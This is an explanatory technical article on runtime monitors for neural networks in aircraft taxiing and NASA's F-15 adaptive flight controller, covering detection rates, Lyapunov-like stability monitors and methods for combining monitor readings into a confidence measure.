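# Runtime monitoring of neural networks during training and in service

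## What a runtime monitor is and what it can watch

A runtime monitor is a separate component that observes a neural network while the network trains or runs, and raises an alarm when the network's behaviour is no longer trustworthy. Designers cannot predict how a network will respond to every input, so engineers attach monitors to networks that steer vehicles, interpret camera images or, more recently, write text and operate software.

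### Networks, training and online learning

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard description. The network consists of layers of nodes. Each node takes the values from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to a constant of its own (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple function. A popular choice of function leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so that a node's value is

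v = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …).

In a small example from the survey, the input is the pair (0, 1) and all biases are zero. A node with weights 4 and 1 outputs 1. Its neighbour, with weights 0 and −2, computes −2 and so outputs 0. These node outputs are the network's activations, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. During training, a program sets the weights by running the network on examples with known answers, measuring the error, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeating this many times.

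An aircraft that taxis without a pilot's input needs a running estimate of its distance from the runway centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a neural network that provides this estimate, which this section uses as its example throughout. The network has more than two million adjustable parameters. It takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels from a camera on the wing and estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional controller turns these two numbers into steering commands. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement for its own version was that the aircraft should always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

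The centreline network is a fixed network, meaning that its weights stop changing before it enters service. In online learning, the weights keep changing in service in response to what the system encounters. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls these two cases "learned" and "learning" AI. It avoids the term "on-line" because readers might think it refers to the internet.

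### Why tests before deployment do not settle safety

Any developer would check the centreline network's safety by running it on many runway images with known positions and counting the errors, but this covers very few of the images the network could receive. Each image holds 216,000 numbers with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images has more than half a million digits. Nearly all of them are random noise, but the realistic ones, which vary by runway, hour, season and state of the paint, still far outnumber any test set. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish testing, which can build confidence, from verification, which provides a mathematical guarantee. At the time of their survey, verification worked only on small networks or with approximations.

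Neural networks are also difficult to certify for use in aircraft. As Darren Cofer of the avionics company Collins Aerospace explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), the certification standard for airborne software requires developers to demonstrate that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Engineers can trace each part of ordinary code to a requirement and investigate any part that no test has exercised, but they have no comparable way to trace two million weights in a neural network.

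Conditions in service also drift away from those of the test. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues report that deployed networks often fall short of their specification after excellent initial results, which they attribute to shifts in the input data and the impossibility of writing enough test cases. Cofer's team produced such a shift on purpose by training a centreline network only on morning images, then running it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Because the demonstration used a deliberately poor network, it does not show how often monitors succeed.

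Test results become outdated sooner when a network keeps learning in service, because the first weight update changes the function that the testers examined. In a passage that Urban Air Mobility News reproduces, the FAA says that developers can assure a learned system during design and validation. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the agency as saying that a system that keeps learning, by contrast, "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance".

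### The four parts of a monitor

Every monitor computes a score from a signal it observes and triggers a reaction when the score crosses a threshold.

For the centreline network, the signal can be the network's estimate of cross-track error together with a second estimate from GPS, and the score can be the difference between them. If the network reports 0.3 m left of the line and GPS gives 1.6 m left, the score is 1.3 m, and a monitor with a threshold of 1 m raises an alarm. The alarm does not show which estimate is wrong, and GPS has errors of its own. Cofer's design therefore keeps three conventional estimates of position, from GPS, inertial sensors and an edge-detection program that finds the painted line, and relies at each moment on the one with the highest confidence.

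Designers often set the threshold from data on normal behaviour, but the resulting alarm rate may not hold on new data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built monitors for a related network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image, and raises an alarm if any of the four falls among the most extreme values in the training set, for instance the outer 1%. Even if the limits cut 1% from both ends of all four ranges, they should flag at most about 8% of images that resemble the training data. The monitor flagged 19% of 2,212 test images of other runways, partly because about a fifth of them were taken from positions outside the range the network was trained for.

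A threshold may also involve time. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models a centreline system in which a guard aborts the taxi only after a set number of consecutive failed checks. This keeps one bad frame from stopping the aircraft, but it also delays the response to a real failure.

Cofer's system reacts with one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitor time to improve their estimates, which avoids some needless stops on the runway. Other systems switch to a simpler fallback or hand control to a person. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) found that most studies stop at flagging a problem and leave open how the system should respond.

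The monitor must be a separate component so that engineers can add or change it without retraining the network. Ferreira and colleagues also cover networks trained to report their own uncertainty or refuse to answer, where changing the safeguard requires retraining. But a separate monitor helps only if it is easier to check than the network, and Cofer himself asks whether this is always achievable. It is plausible on a runway with GPS. For many vision tasks, however, no conventional method can do the network's job, so the monitor must also learn from data what normal looks like.

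### Where a monitor can attach

In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) asked what to monitor and how to analyse the monitored data in a NASA F-15 controller whose neural network kept learning in flight. They drew a boundary around familiar data to detect abnormal patterns in the network's inputs. They applied a stability measure from control theory to its internal structure to look for signs that its learning was converging, and they calculated a confidence figure for each output to monitor volatility over time.

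The survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) also divides what a monitor can watch into three groups: inputs, internal representations and outputs. Here "internal" refers to the activations that a network with fixed weights produces for one image, whereas Liu and colleagues meant a network whose structure was changing as it learned. The survey leaves out the learning process because it covers only monitors that run beside a network during forward passes and do not modify it. Together, the two accounts give four places to attach a monitor: the learning process, the inputs, the internal activations and the outputs.

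A monitor on the learning process tracks quantities such as the error after each update or the size of the weight changes. It can detect learning that diverges or never settles. Suppose that the centreline network kept learning during taxi, with GPS positions as the correct answers, and that the GPS receiver developed a steady offset of two metres. The network would learn the offset, its measured error would fall, and the monitor would show normal convergence. This is one reason to check the inputs as well, and Liu and colleagues put a filter in front of their network to keep temporary disturbances out of the training data. A fixed network does not learn in service, so only the developer can monitor its learning, before service begins.

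Ferreira and colleagues judge that input monitors work best against sensor defects and changes in light or weather, and miss subtler changes in what an image contains. For example, afternoon light on the runway changes the brightness of the whole image, but obscured centreline markings may leave brightness and contrast normal. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists obscured markings among the causes that can start an aircraft moving towards the runway's edge. An input monitor has no information about the network itself, so it rejects strange images that the network would have handled and passes familiar ones that the network gets wrong. It also misses faults inside the machine. *TERMon* (2026), which proposes a monitor for small devices, cites attacks that severely degrade a network's accuracy by flipping a few bits of its stored weights, while the input stays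 normal.

Activations carry information about both the input and the network's processing of it. A simple internal monitor records the range of values that each node takes on the training data and raises an alarm when a new input pushes a node outside its range. Schotschneider and colleagues rate internal monitoring above the other two groups against ordinary errors, novel inputs (inputs unlike the training data) and deliberate attacks. They based these ratings on a review of sixteen published methods, many of them tested on small standard image sets, and did not compare the methods in a common test. Ferreira and colleagues are more reserved, finding no agreement on which layer to observe and results that vary between datasets.

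The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues gives some support for that caution. On ordinary test images, their activation monitor caught about as many errors as the input monitor, with fewer than half the false alarms. On images with the heaviest artificial noise, it flagged 6% of those the network got wrong and 46% of those it got right, which is worse than flagging at random. Dario and colleagues attribute this kind of weakness to the monitor's dependence on a network that the noise has already disturbed. Another probable reason is that this monitor examines only the activations behind detected runways, so it has little to examine when the network detects none. Online learning would add another problem, because the recorded ranges go out of date as the weights change.

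The steering controller receives the network's outputs, so an output monitor comes closest to the consequences. It can compare an estimate with physical limits, with the previous frame or with another sensor. At 25 knots an aircraft moves about 1.3 m forward in a tenth of a second, so an estimate that jumps 3 m sideways in that time must be wrong. A smooth error is much harder to catch. If the network locks on to the painted line at the runway's edge, its estimates will be steady and plausible but wrong, and only an independent source such as GPS will reveal the error. The network's own confidence is a weak substitute because networks often give highly confident wrong answers in unfamiliar conditions. Cofer adds a check further downstream on whether the whole system is in a safe state, meaning that the aircraft is still where it should be on the runway, regardless of the network's output.

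Where a monitor is attached also affects what its alarm means. An alarm from an input monitor means that the input is unusual, which may or may not matter. Dario and colleagues point out that when a monitor watches activations or outputs, an alarm could mean that the input was new or that the network mishandled a familiar one, and nobody can be sure which. They therefore judge such monitors by whether the network's answer was wrong, not by whether the input was new.

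### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Testers must decide what counts as a failure before they can evaluate a monitor. This is easy for a network that names objects, because the name is either right or wrong. The centreline network outputs a distance, which is always off by some amount, so somebody has to choose an error limit, such as 1.5 m, beyond which an estimate counts as a failure, as Ferreira and colleagues note for networks of this type. This limit is separate from the monitor's threshold. Testers need the true position to apply the limit. The monitor doesn't have the true position, so it compares its score with the threshold instead.

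The detection rate is the share of real failures on which the monitor raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases on which it raises one. In an invented example, the GPS comparison runs at three thresholds on 1,000 camera frames, 100 of which are failures.

| Threshold | Alarms on the 100 failures | Alarms on the 900 acceptable frames | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
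| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 m | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% |
| 1.0 m | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.5 m | 95 | 270 | 95% | 30% |

Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate can fall. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It runs from the corner where the monitor never raises an alarm to the corner where it always does. A monitor that raised alarms at random would trace the straight diagonal between them, and a better monitor's curve bends towards full detection with no false alarms. Moving the threshold only selects a different point on the curve, so the designer needs a better signal or a better score to improve the curve itself.

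Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The area is convenient for comparing methods, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would accept, so some evaluations report the detection rate at one fixed false alarm rate. A common choice is 5%, and *TERMon* uses a stricter 1%. At 1%, a monitor on a camera that delivers ten images a second still raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and where failures are rare, most alarms may be false.

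A monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate each mean little without the other. On the noisiest runway images, the input monitor of Dario and colleagues scored 100% on both, because it rejected every image.

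## Stability monitors for a flight controller that learns in the air

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to keep a damaged aircraft controllable by letting part of its flight controller learn in the air. Williams, in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, lists locked or failed control surfaces and unforeseen damage among the conditions the system had to handle. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B. Researchers also used the project's learning network in an early attempt to monitor online learning as it happens.

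### The baseline network and the network that corrects it

The controller uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work out how far to move each control surface when the pilot moves the stick. The model relies on numbers called stability and control derivatives. Each derivative is the rate at which a force or turning moment on the aircraft changes with one quantity, such as the angle of the wing to the airflow or the position of a control surface. Ailerons, for example, are hinged panels on the wings that make the aircraft roll. If the aircraft loses half of one, moving the remaining half produces less roll than before, and a controller that still uses the old derivative will command too little movement.

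*Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control* (Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak, 2003) describes how the F-15 controller gets 26 of its derivatives for the current flight condition from a baseline network. Engineers trained this fixed network on the ground with wind-tunnel data. When the controller flew with this network alone in 1999, pilots found that the aircraft followed their roll commands closely but their pitch commands less well. The suspected cause was that the wind-tunnel model had rectangular engine nozzles and the aircraft had round ones, so the baseline was probably slightly wrong even for an undamaged aircraft.

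Real-time parameter identification estimates the derivatives from the most recent ten seconds of flight data, by correlating the aircraft's movements with those of its control surfaces. Because the F-15 moves several surfaces together, the program cannot easily separate their effects, so it estimates only 13 derivatives and takes the other 13 from the baseline network. Its estimates also become erratic when the aircraft is not manoeuvring. Validity tests therefore check the estimated error of each derivative, whether the aircraft is moving enough, and whether the estimate has passed for several frames in a row.

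Parameter identification keeps no long-term record of its results. The Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS) network provides the memory, and it is the only part of the system that learns in flight. It learns the difference between the identified derivative and the baseline estimate, and stores this correction together with the flight condition in which it arose. The controller then uses

derivative = baseline estimate + correction recalled from the DCS network.

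Mladenovski (2004) writes in *Information fusion schemes for real time risk assessment in adaptive control systems* that the DCS network corrects the identified values, but in NASA's own account the network's output is added to the baseline.

Hageman and colleagues tested the complete system in a piloted simulation. Five seconds into the run, they altered the simulated aircraft's pitch behaviour, and its response to the next pitch command differed significantly from what the pilot had asked for. At ten seconds they switched on the learning, and the pilot moved the aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw to produce data. When the pilot then repeated the pitch command, the aircraft followed it closely. The network also corrected the baseline's original error, which accounted for part of the improvement.

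Hageman and colleagues planned to first run the learning software on the aircraft without connecting it to the controller. A NASA release in SpaceNews later announced that flights evaluating both programs were complete, and described the identification algorithm as passive.

### How a DCS network grows

Jorgensen developed the network at NASA's Ames Research Center to learn the derivatives of the F-15, and described it in *Direct Adaptive Aircraft Control Using Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (1997). Each node has a position in the same space as the data, unlike the nodes of the layered network in the centreline example, and together the nodes represent the data with a small set of points. For the F-15, a data point combines a flight condition, such as speed and angle of attack, with the corrections that apply there. To recall a correction, the network finds the node nearest to the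 current flight condition and uses the values stored at that node and its neighbours.

When a new data point x arrives for learning, the program finds the nearest node and the second nearest. The Kohonen rule then moves the nearest node, at position w, part of the way towards the point:

w_new = w + ε(x − w),

where ε is a fraction such as 0.1. Nodes with a connection to the nearest node also move, usually by a smaller fraction. In the DCS version, the size of the step depends on the error as well. The Hebbian rule adjusts the connections. It strengthens the link between the nearest and second-nearest nodes, while links that new data do not reinforce fade away. Nodes that represent adjacent parts of the data therefore end up as neighbours.

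The network also adds nodes, starting with two and inserting others where they will most reduce the overall error (NASA Tech Briefs, 2006). In one flight simulated by Hageman and colleagues, it grew to 19 nodes with 68 connections. The F-15 design uses five such networks, one for each of three turning moments and two forces, because a single network for all 26 corrections trained slowly and let the axes interfere with one another.

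### Why the West Virginia group proposed monitoring

Bojan Cukic and colleagues at West Virginia University, partly funded by NASA, proposed monitoring this learning. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues in the group explain why in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (V&V is verification and validation). The DCS network's function after a failure depends on data that the failure produces, and nobody can list in advance every way an aircraft might break. They conclude that traditional techniques are "practically useless" for systems that learn online.

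That conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. Engineers can still run the learning algorithm through simulated failures before flight, as NASA did, and the group itself relied on simulations and mathematical proofs. Mladenovski makes a more moderate case. Earlier proposals for verifying adaptive systems resembled the standard software lifecycle. Mladenovski considers them very difficult to carry out, but notes that dynamic monitoring was already one of their several layers.

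The group chose to monitor stability, meaning the network's tendency to settle when it learns. In experiments, Liu and colleagues had seen the network's performance deteriorate when data arrived at varying rates or contained abrupt jumps. They describe this as a loss of the network's ability to stabilise itself. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, a doctoral dissertation from the same group, calls stability a "heuristic measure of correctness". This choice let the group use a well-developed mathematical method, though a network can also settle on a wrong answer.

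### Lyapunov's method

A ball rolling in a bowl with friction eventually comes to rest at the bottom. One can show this without calculating its path, because its energy never increases and is lowest at the bottom. Lyapunov's method applies the same reasoning to other systems. It uses a Lyapunov function, a non-negative number computed from the system's state. If this number never rises, the system is stable.

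Let s be the state, measured so that s = 0 is the resting state. A Lyapunov function V must satisfy three conditions in a region around that state:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(s) > 0 for every other s in the region;
- V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t)) ≤ 0 at every step t.

Together, the conditions guarantee that a system that starts close to the resting state stays close to it. If V also strictly decreases at every step when the system is not at rest, the system approaches the resting state, which is called asymptotic stability. The stability is global if the system approaches the resting state from every possible starting point.

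The simplest case of DCS learning has one node and one data point that never changes. Let e = x − w be the node's error. After one application of the Kohonen rule, the error is (1 − ε)e. Taking V = e² gives

V_new = (1 − ε)²V.

With ε = 0.1, V falls by 19% at every step, so the node converges on the data point wherever it starts. This proves convergence without test runs.

Now suppose the node has settled at 0 and the data point jumps to 1. The error jumps from 0 to 1 and V rises with it, which violates the third condition. The learning rule still works as before, but the resting state has moved to 1. If the data point stays there, V falls again as the node catches up.

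Yerramalla's work has the same division. The dissertation proves that learning converges within a bounded time for the DCS network and two other designs, Sigma-Pi and Adaline, but only for data that do not vary. For data that change over time, Yerramalla developed monitors that track Lyapunov-like functions. These are error measures that an engineer follows like a Lyapunov function, but without a proof that they must fall. In flight the data change continually, and most abruptly when something breaks, so the proofs do not cover the failures in which the pilot most needs a guarantee. Liu and colleagues do find a use for the proofs in flight, since the system could switch the monitor off to save computing time in conditions that engineers have already judged safe.

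### Four distances

The four Lyapunov-like monitors measure how far the training data lie from the nodes of the DCS network. Mladenovski gives their definitions, which this invented example illustrates. Suppose four nodes lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3 and 6, each connected to the next. A data point arrives at 2.2, and a later one at 9.

| Monitor | Distance it measures | Data point at 2.2 | Data point at 9 |
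| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest node | From the data point to the nearest node | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Second-nearest node | From the data point to the second-nearest node | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Neighbours | Mean distance from the data point to the nodes connected to the nearest node | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Non-neighbours | Mean distance from the data point to the nodes not connected to the nearest node | 3.8 | 7.5 |

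All four values rise when the data move away from the nodes, but by different amounts. The distances to the nearest and second-nearest nodes depend only on where the nodes are, which the Kohonen rule controls. The two means also depend on the connections, which the Hebbian rule controls. Liu and colleagues found that the four values react with different intensities to different failures, and Mladenovski later combined them into a single confidence measure. Even without combining them, an engineer can follow four curves more easily than the several dozen needed to check every dimension of the data separately.

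By these definitions, only the distance to the nearest node must be zero when the network fits its data. If the network in the example placed a new node exactly at 9, the second-nearest node would still be 3 away, at position 6. The other three monitors can fall far below a peak, but they reach zero only if several nodes occupy the same place, so strictly speaking they do not satisfy the condition V(0) = 0.

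The values also depend on how the engineers scale the data. Hageman and colleagues typically gave the most weight to Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), followed by angle of attack. With this weighting, a change in Mach number produces a larger distance than an equally unusual change in altitude. The team expected to adjust the scaling between flights, and they would have to reset any alarm threshold on these distances each time they did.

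### The two simulated failures

Liu and colleagues tried the monitors on one of the five DCS networks, using data from an F-15 simulator at West Virginia University. Each data point, or frame, contained four sensor readings and three derivative errors, the differences between the identified derivatives and the baseline. The simulator produced 20 frames a second, and each run lasted about 200 frames, or ten seconds. At frame 100, the simulator introduced a failure. In one run, the left stabilator (one side of the movable horizontal tail) locked at +3 degrees. In the other, the aircraft lost half of its right aileron.

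The monitors showed no marked spikes before the stabilator failed, and they rose sharply at frame 100 in both runs. After the stabilator failure, they approached zero within about 50 frames, or two and a half seconds. Recovery from the aileron failure took longer, as Liu and colleagues expected, because the damage was more severe. Their separate novelty detector, which compares incoming data with data from normal flight, also placed the aileron data further from normal than the stabilator data.

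Liu and colleagues interpret each spike as the successful detection of a failure and as a sign that the network's output deserves little confidence while it adapts. They interpret the later fall as evidence that the network has adapted to the failure. The timing is consistent with both interpretations, since the spikes appeared in the same frame as the failure and the network took longer to learn the worse damage.

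Two runs are too few to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate, and both failures were sudden, which is the easiest kind to detect. A sudden failure moves the data away from the nodes before the network can adapt, whereas the network can follow a gradual one. In the one-node example with ε = 0.1, a data point that jumps from 0 to 1 produces an error of 1. If the point instead moves from 0 to 1 at 0.01 per frame, the node follows it and the error never exceeds 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would catch only the jump. The monitor might therefore miss a slowly loosening control surface or a drifting sensor.

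Yerramalla evaluated the monitors more systematically, using ROC curves to measure how well they detect stable and unstable learning. The curves do not measure how often the network sends the controller a wrong correction, which is the failure that endangers the aircraft. The two measures would agree only if wrong corrections and unstable learning always occurred together.

The dissertation also derives a way to predict recovery time. Given the size of a disturbance, it predicts how many learning cycles the network needs to return to a stable state. The one-node example shows why such a prediction is possible. If the error starts at A and shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε each cycle, it falls below a tolerance τ after

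n = ln(A/τ) / −ln(1 − ε)

cycles, rounded up. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, a disturbance of 1 takes 44 cycles and one of 2 takes 51. At 20 cycles a second, these are 2.2 and 2.55 seconds. The calculation for a growing network with many nodes is more complicated, but the use would be similar. A monitor could compare the actual recovery with the predicted one and raise an alarm if the error was still high after the expected time. That would separate a network that is adapting normally from one that is failing to adapt, which the height of the spike alone cannot do. The prediction assumes that the data stay put after the disturbance, however, and a pilot with a damaged aircraft is likely to change speed and height.

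### One point per cycle or a buffer of data

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* distinguishes two ways of training the DCS network in flight. In Type I learning, the network trains on one new data point every control cycle. In Type II learning, which the paper also describes as quasi-online, the system collects data in a buffer and trains the network on it.

The paper restricts the stability monitors to Type I learning because their design makes them very sensitive to rapid changes in the learning, which are harder to see with a buffer. If 199 of the 200 points in a buffer coincide with nodes and the newest point is at a distance of 1 from its nearest node, the mean distance over the buffer is only 0.005. If the network trains only when the buffer is ready, the error may also fall in steps that reflect the training schedule more than the state of the aircraft.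 For Type II learning, the group therefore judged each output separately with a confidence figure, the validity index.

The distinction matters for the NASA system because its data pass through more stages than the Type I description suggests. Mladenovski states that the DCS network trains in every frame. But in the version that Hageman and colleagues describe, the network learns from a training set, adjustable rules determine which data enter that set, and each identified derivative is an average over ten seconds. An entire run in the study by Liu and colleagues lasts ten seconds. If their simulator used the same averaging window, most of the data behind each identified derivative still came from before the stabilator failure two and a half seconds after it occurred. The network could have fitted the identified derivatives closely while they were still changing.

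When NASA analysed flight data from early 2003, parameter identification produced no valid estimates during the first series of manoeuvres because the flight conditions were changing too quickly. If no correction for an axis passes the validity tests, the DCS network for that axis does not train, and monitors that measure the distance from new training points stay low because they have nothing to measure. A low reading can therefore mean that the network fits the data well or that it has stopped receiving any. An engineer needs the validity flags displayed next to the monitors to tell which.

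### What a return to zero establishes

A spike is good evidence that the data have moved away from the network's nodes, but it is weaker evidence of damage, because a sensor fault, a poor estimate from parameter identification or a flight condition new to the network would also cause one. The derivatives change rapidly near the speed of sound even on a healthy aircraft, so Hageman and colleagues wanted the network to place extra nodes there.

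The return to a low value shows that the network fits its training targets again, but the targets may be wrong, as with the centreline network that learned a GPS offset. Suppose a derivative's true value after damage is 0.6, the baseline network gives 1.0, and parameter identification wrongly estimates 0.8. The DCS network learns a correction of −0.2 and the distance to the nearest node falls to zero, but the controller uses 0.8 instead of the true 0.6.

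This could happen in the F-15 system because of how it calculates its targets. If the system identifies a derivative in flight, an error in the baseline estimate of that derivative does little harm, because the system subtracts the baseline when the network learns and adds it back when the controller uses the result. Parameter identification takes the other 13 derivatives from the baseline and treats them as correct. Hageman and colleagues warn that where these are wrong, the identified values will shift to compensate. Together, the derivatives may still describe the aircraft well when its surfaces move together in the usual way, but the surfaces may no longer do so after one is damaged. The DCS network would learn the shifted values without any sign of instability.

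A good fit at the training points is also weak evidence that the network will be accurate in other flight conditions. In an early version of the NASA software, the network sometimes recalled corrections from hardly trained nodes that were still close to their starting value of zero. The engineers solved this by setting every node to the first valid correction. The stability monitors are poorly suited to finding such a fault because they measure distances from the current training data, while the controller may need a correction at a different speed or angle of attack.

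Finally, correct derivatives do not guarantee that the aircraft will fly well, since the controller must still find surface movements that compensate for the damage. Liu and colleagues accept that convergence does not show whether the network has handled the failure adequately. They leave that judgment to a verification engineer, who must consider the safety requirements of the whole system. An engineer can make this judgment after a simulation, but a pilot with a jammed stabilator has to rely on whatever the system can check during the flight.

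NASA's second-generation system used different kinds of network, which corrected the controller's commands directly instead of learning derivatives. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, compared three of them in simulation. When the right stabilator locked at +8 degrees, two of the networks enabled the controller to cope, but the third, a Sigma-Pi network, did not. The controller could not cope without a network either. The researchers judged success by how closely the aircraft's rotation matched that of the controller's reference model. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report on later flights that tested a directly adaptive network of this generation with a simulated frozen stabilator.

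The four distances do not apply to a Sigma-Pi network, which multiplies and adds its inputs and has no nodes with positions in the data. For the second-generation system, Napolitano and colleagues designed a safety monitor that checks the aircraft as well as the software. Among other checks, it compares the commanded rates of roll, pitch and yaw with the actual ones, using limits it calculates from the signals' statistics. This comparison can reveal a wrong correction even when the learning remains stable, provided the correction makes the aircraft's response differ from the command.

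## Combining several monitors into one measure of confidence

A pilot has no time to study the four distance curves of the DCS network in flight. Someone must also decide how much it matters when one distance jumps and the other three barely move. In *Run-time assessment of neural network control systems*, Cukic, Fuller and colleagues (2006) proposed combining the four values into a confidence measure, a number between 0 and 1 for how far the network's output should be trusted. They combined the values in two ways, with a rule for combining evidence and with fuzzy logic. Their chapter outlines the method, and the thesis by Mladenovski, a co-author of the chapter, gives the formulas, settings and simulation results that follow.

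### From distances to beliefs

The four distances have no fixed upper limit, and a value that is ordinary for one monitor may be extreme for another. Mladenovski therefore divides each value by the largest value that monitor has produced so far. If the distance to the nearest node has peaked at 3.0 and is now 0.6, the scaled value is 0.2. The distances are usually large early in training and shrink as the network fits the data, so Mladenovski expects a later fault to appear as a spike close to 1.

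The method treats this reading as the degree of belief E that the network misrepresents its data, and C = 1 − E as the degree of belief that the network's output can be trusted. A reading of 0.2 therefore gives E = 0.2 and C = 0.8. This step is a convention, since the reading only means that the distance is a fifth of the largest recorded.

### Dempster's rule and Murphy's rule

Dempster–Shafer theory is a method for combining evidence from several sources. Each source divides a total belief of 1 among the possible propositions, and Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their beliefs. Suppose one monitor assigns 0.3 to E and 0.7 to C, and another assigns 0.8 to E and 0.2 to C. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for E and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for C. The remaining 0.62 comes from pairs in which one monitor supports E and the other C. Dempster's rule discards these contradictory pairs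 and rescales the rest, so the combined belief in E is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63.

The rule assumes that the sources are independent. Two monitors that both read 0.8 give a combined belief of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. That increase makes sense only if the monitors use separate evidence. The four distances all come from the same data and nodes, so Mladenovski treats them as dependent.

Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher, had found Dempster's rule unsuitable for combining the sensors of mobile robots and modified it. Murphy's rule raises each product to a power n between 0 and 1:

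E₁₂ = (E₁E₂)ⁿ / ((E₁E₂)ⁿ + (C₁C₂)ⁿ).

Setting n = 1 gives Dempster's rule. The more closely the sources are correlated, the lower n should be. Mladenovski did not know how strongly the four monitors depend on one another and chose the neutral value of 0.5. With n = 0.5, readings of 0.3 and 0.8 combine to 0.57, and two readings of 0.8 combine to 0.8.

The effect of n is easier to see in odds, meaning E divided by C. A belief of 0.8 has odds of 4. Murphy's rule multiplies the two odds and raises the product to the power n, so two beliefs of 0.8 give odds of 16ⁿ. At n = 1 the odds are 16, which is a belief of 0.94. At n = 0.25 they are 2, which is a belief of 0.67, so combining two monitors that agree would lower the belief. At n = 0.5 the odds stay at 4, and this is the only n that leaves a belief shared by both monitors unchanged.

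### Why the order matters

The rule combines two beliefs at a time, so Mladenovski combines the first two monitors, then combines the result with the third, and then with the fourth. With n = 0.5, each step gives the new reading as much weight as all the earlier ones together. In log-odds, the last reading has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and the first two 1/8 each.

There is no obvious reason to put any particular monitor last, so Mladenovski calculates the highest and lowest results that any order can give. The thesis proves by induction that sorting the beliefs in E from smallest to largest gives the highest combined belief, and that the reverse order gives the lowest. This is plausible because the highest result must come from giving the largest reading the largest weight. With sorting, the program doesn't have to try every order, of which there are 24 for four monitors and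 more than 3.6 million for ten.

The table works through invented readings of 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Step | Smallest reading first | Belief in E | Largest reading first | Belief in E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combine two readings | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Add another | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Add the last | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.39 |

Confidence is 1 − E, so it lies between 0.24 and 0.61. Low readings of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1 give a confidence between 0.92 and 0.94. Dempster's rule would give 0.99997 for the same readings, which is far too high for four measurements of the same network.

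Mladenovski advises against trusting the network while both confidence values are low and the gap between them is large. However, the gap measures how much the monitors disagree, so an alarm that required both conditions would miss the case in which every monitor shows trouble. If all four readings are 0.9, the confidence is 0.1 in every order and the gap is zero. If one reading is 0.9 and the other three are 0.05, the confidence lies between 0.59 and 0.91.

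Disagreement between monitors can be useful as a separate signal. Murphy (1998), in *Dempster-Shafer theory for sensor fusion in autonomous mobile robots*, used a measure of conflict between a robot's sensors as such a signal. When the sensors disagreed, the robot either compensated within certain limits or investigated further.

Dempster–Shafer theory also allows a source to leave some of its belief uncommitted by assigning it to "E or C". Mladenovski's method does not use this option, which would help when the DCS network receives no valid training data, because the method converts the resulting low distances into high confidence. If a monitor with no data could leave all its belief uncommitted, the display could show that the confidence was unknown.

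### Fuzzy logic as an alternative

Mladenovski also used a fuzzy rule system to combine the same monitor readings. In fuzzy logic, a value can belong partly to several categories. The system's categories are "good" (close to 0), "normal" (around 0.5) and "bad" (close to 1), so a reading of 0.2 might be 60% good and 40% normal.

Each rule assigns one of five levels of confidence (very low, low, medium, high or very high) to a combination of categories. With three categories for each of four monitors, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and the system has a rule for every one. Four categories would require 256 rules and five would require 625, and the flight computer would have to process all of them in every frame.

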